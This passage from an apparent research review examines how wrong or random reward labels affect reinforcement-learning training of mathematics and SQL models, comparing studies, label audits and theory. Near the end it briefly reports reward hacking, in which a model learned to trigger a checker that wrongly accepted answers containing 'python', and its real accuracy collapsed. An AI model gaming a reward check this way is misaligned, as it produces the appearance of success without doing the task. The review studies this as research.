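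If four of the 16 answers match the label, each of the four gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If none match, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label "inactive" if the model never produces it and "active" if the model sometimes does. Training rewards a mistake when the label is active, but only wastes the question when it is inactive.

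### Large gains from wrong answers and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. To get wrong answers, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the table shows the gains from there.

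| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, kept the correct answer key but reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, rewarding every wrong answer to those questions and no right ones. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise, but training collapsed when the share reached 50%.

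Both papers attribute these results to what the models had learned in pretraining. Lv and colleagues suggest that an answer can be wrong and still contain useful reasoning. When they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer, accuracy peaked at 70.2%, though it later declined as the model's reasoning became too long to finish. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training, even though it couldn't run the code, and that those answers were correct more often than the rest. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without training.

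Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers also helps because many of these answers are close to the right one, and because the model must still finish with an answer the checker can read to earn the reward.

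The gains depend heavily on the model and the test. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, gained little from uninformative rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data was collected, such rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Some MATH-500 questions may have been in that model's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown 60% of each MATH-500 question and could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

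Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a different objection: several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, report starting accuracies well below those in official or standardised evaluations. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from learning the answer format.

### Checking that the wrong answers were wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of Shao and colleagues' "incorrect" answers and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the software had failed to recognise the right answer because it was written in a different form.

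Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, listed every valid answer to each question, and a program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list. GPT-5 then judged any answer the program still counted as wrong. They reviewed 100 of these judgements by hand, improved the instructions and reviewed 100 new judgements. They found no errors in the last sample, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

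This process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample happened to contain unusually many, or some correct answers are still in the data.

The original experiment therefore had a noise rate of at most 84%, not 100%. Anyone who corrupts labels to test robustness has to check that the new labels are wrong. This is trivial with two classes, because flipping a correct label always makes it wrong, but it is much harder in mathematics, where an answer that differs from the key may still be right.

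### Training on verified wrong answers

Zhu and Kang retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after the correct answers were removed from the training data. The retrained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on questions from the AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on questions from the AMC competition. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

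Zhu and Kang's evidence contradicts the claim that wrong answers work nearly as well as right ones, but it does not support their broader conclusion that the earlier findings are invalid. Training on wrong answers still raised the model's score above the untrained model's when each had one attempt per question. The check also does not apply to the random rewards, which involve no answer key.

The correct answers in the data probably don't account for the whole difference between the two studies. The deficit on MATH-500 was 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment and 9 in Zhu and Kang's. In Zhu and Kang's tests, going from no wrong answers to all wrong answers lowered scores by 9.8 points on average. If the loss is roughly proportional to the noise rate, 16.4% correct answers would account for about 1.6 points of the 4-point difference. Training length may explain some of the rest. Zhu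 and Kang's model peaked after about 200 steps on wrong answers and then got worse, while it kept improving for about 600 steps on correct ones. Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps.

Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026, the month before Zhu and Kang's paper appeared, so the revision isn't a reply to it. The revised abstract no longer gives the figure for wrong answers, and it adds that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

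Zhu and Kang also mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions. Average accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 points at 10% noise and 9.8 at 100%, and they conclude that no noise rate is safe. The trend is convincing, but the smallest losses are hard to distinguish from chance because an accuracy of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points.

Noise also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Given several attempts per question, the model trained only on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens (words or parts of words) on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

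### Algorithms that didn't help

At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang tried five changes to GRPO:

- Dr. GRPO removes biases in how the algorithm weighs answers.
- TIS corrects for differences between the model that writes the answers and the one being trained.
- DAPO skips questions on which every answer gets the same reward, and loosens the clipping.
- SAPO adapts the clipping to the advantages.
- PGFC adjusts the rewards for a known noise rate.

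None of the methods gained more than 2 points over ordinary GRPO on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. This is a strict test, since a method could do much better on two benchmarks and still fail. But the methods' accuracy curves during training were nearly indistinguishable from ordinary GRPO's, so the negative result doesn't depend on that criterion.

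PGFC's failure is the most informative because Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. It assumes errors are equally likely on all questions, but these wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give.

### Random numbers as answers

Replacing the recorded answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did the most damage. After two passes through the data, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

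Random answers do harm even though the model would seldom match them, and the advantage formula suggests why. If one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is 3.9, more than twice that of each match in a group with four matches. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare lucky matches, and the best way to get more of them is to guess numbers in the right range without solving the problem. Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation.

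Yang and colleagues replaced correct labels with strings that the model was unlikely to write, so its answers rarely matched a wrong label by chance. With 90% of the labels replaced, Qwen3-4B-Base still averaged 36.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8% before training. In effect, the model was learning from the 80 questions out of 800 that still had correct answers. Such a small set can be enough, as Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they raised a small Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 accuracy by about 30 points with only eight questions.

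### Human errors in database queries

Wrong answers taken from the model may differ from the errors people make. Zhu and Kang, who also worked on the audit of text-to-SQL leaderboards, therefore ran a second experiment with real annotation errors. They drew 600 training examples at random from BIRD, one of the two benchmarks in that audit. One author proposed corrections and another checked them, which changed 372 examples (62%).

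They trained five language models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Training on the original examples left the models 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. PGFC didn't consistently help here either, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

This is Zhu and Kang's strongest evidence, because the errors are real and the loss appeared in models from several developers. Their test labels may be a weakness. They used a version of BIRD's test set with 161 corrected examples, but the audit had found about 260 faulty examples in what appears to be the same set. If the remaining errors resemble the training errors, they would favour the models trained on uncorrected data, and the true loss would be larger than reported.

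### Higher reward, lower accuracy

During the mathematics training, the model's average reward was 149% higher when it trained on wrong answers than on correct ones, although its test accuracy was lower. A developer who looked only at the reward would therefore have preferred to train on the wrong answers.

The average reward is the share of training answers that match the key, so it is a form of training accuracy, and its difference from test accuracy is a kind of train–validation gap. Unlike in the classification experiments, a large gap here need not be a sign of memorisation, because the labels were the model's own most common answers and the reward could be high before it had memorised anything. If the clean run used the same questions, its reward was low partly because they were chosen from those the model usually got wrong.

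Zhu and Kang describe the result as a loop in which rewards for familiar mistakes make the model more confident in them and less likely to explore alternatives. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides some causal evidence. A model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated quickly, but its performance stayed stable when the experimenters masked the wrong majority answers.

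Reward can also stay nearly the same as noise increases. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model's reward curves were almost the same at every noise rate, while its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell once half or more of the labels were wrong. A validation set with correct answers would reveal the problem in both cases, but one with the same kind of wrong answers would not.

### A threshold for random errors

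Theory gives some support to the more optimistic side. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a checker whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right. They summarise its quality as

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then in a simplified model of GRPO it changes over time as

dp/dt = −c × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

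where c is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, so noise slows learning without changing where it ends. When J is zero, there is no systematic learning, and when J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. Reversing 40% of rewards at random gives a J of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and reversing half gives 0, which matches the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw at 50%.

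Rad and colleagues' tests on programming tasks showed the same change of direction at J = 0. But real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in these tests reached 20.8% with clean rewards and only 14.6% to 16.0% at J = 0.3.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. Average scores stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than 1 point.

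Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a question came up, and they acknowledge that this doesn't represent a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the program tests with a small language model as judge, the best score in their single run was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for exact tests.

### Errors the model already favours

A wrong answer key violates Rad and colleagues' assumption. If a question has one right answer and the key records a different one, the checker never rewards the right answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so J is negative whenever that question comes up. The model can still learn to solve it, but only through skills it learns from other questions.

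Yang and colleagues' theory includes this transfer between questions. Early in training, right answers become more likely even on mislabelled questions if the noise rate is below

threshold = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much learning on correctly labelled questions helps with mislabelled ones. If the advantages are equally large, the threshold is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. A model can keep learning below the threshold and still end up worse than one trained on clean data, so this is consistent with Zhu and Kang's claim that no noise rate is safe.

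The theory also assumes that the model initially gives the right answer more often than the wrong answer in the key. Zhu and Kang's data deliberately breaks this assumption, because each wrong answer was the one the model gave most often. Lv and colleagues' reversals did not depend on what the model tended to answer. Zhu and Kang object that such random reversals are unrealistic, because an error in a fixed answer key is the same every time. The objection is fair, but human errors won't always match the model's most common mistakes, so Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment may be unusually harsh.

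Rahman and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's. Rahman and colleagues also used the model's most common wrong answers as labels, yet Qwen models held up on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Their choice of questions may be one reason. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 16 tries, and spread them evenly over levels of difficulty. On the easier questions, the right answer would have been more common than any wrong one.

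How often a checker makes errors can matter much less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

### Repairing the answer key during training

Some methods do help under certain conditions. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction behind PGFC raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected right answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

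Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), replaces recorded answers during training. The model's most common answer to a question becomes the new label if its share of attempts is rising and it has also been the most common answer over past training. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks. For active noise, Yang and colleagues took the wrong labels from the model's current answers throughout training.

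| Labels wrong | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR scored higher in every row, but with active noise its gain fell from 5.8 points to 1.7 and then rose to 6.4, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. At 90% active noise, ordinary GRPO left the model worse than before training, and with OLR it ended about where it started.

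OLR would probably do little for Zhu and Kang's mathematics data. It relies on the model's most common answer being right, but in that data the most common answer was the wrong one already in the answer key.
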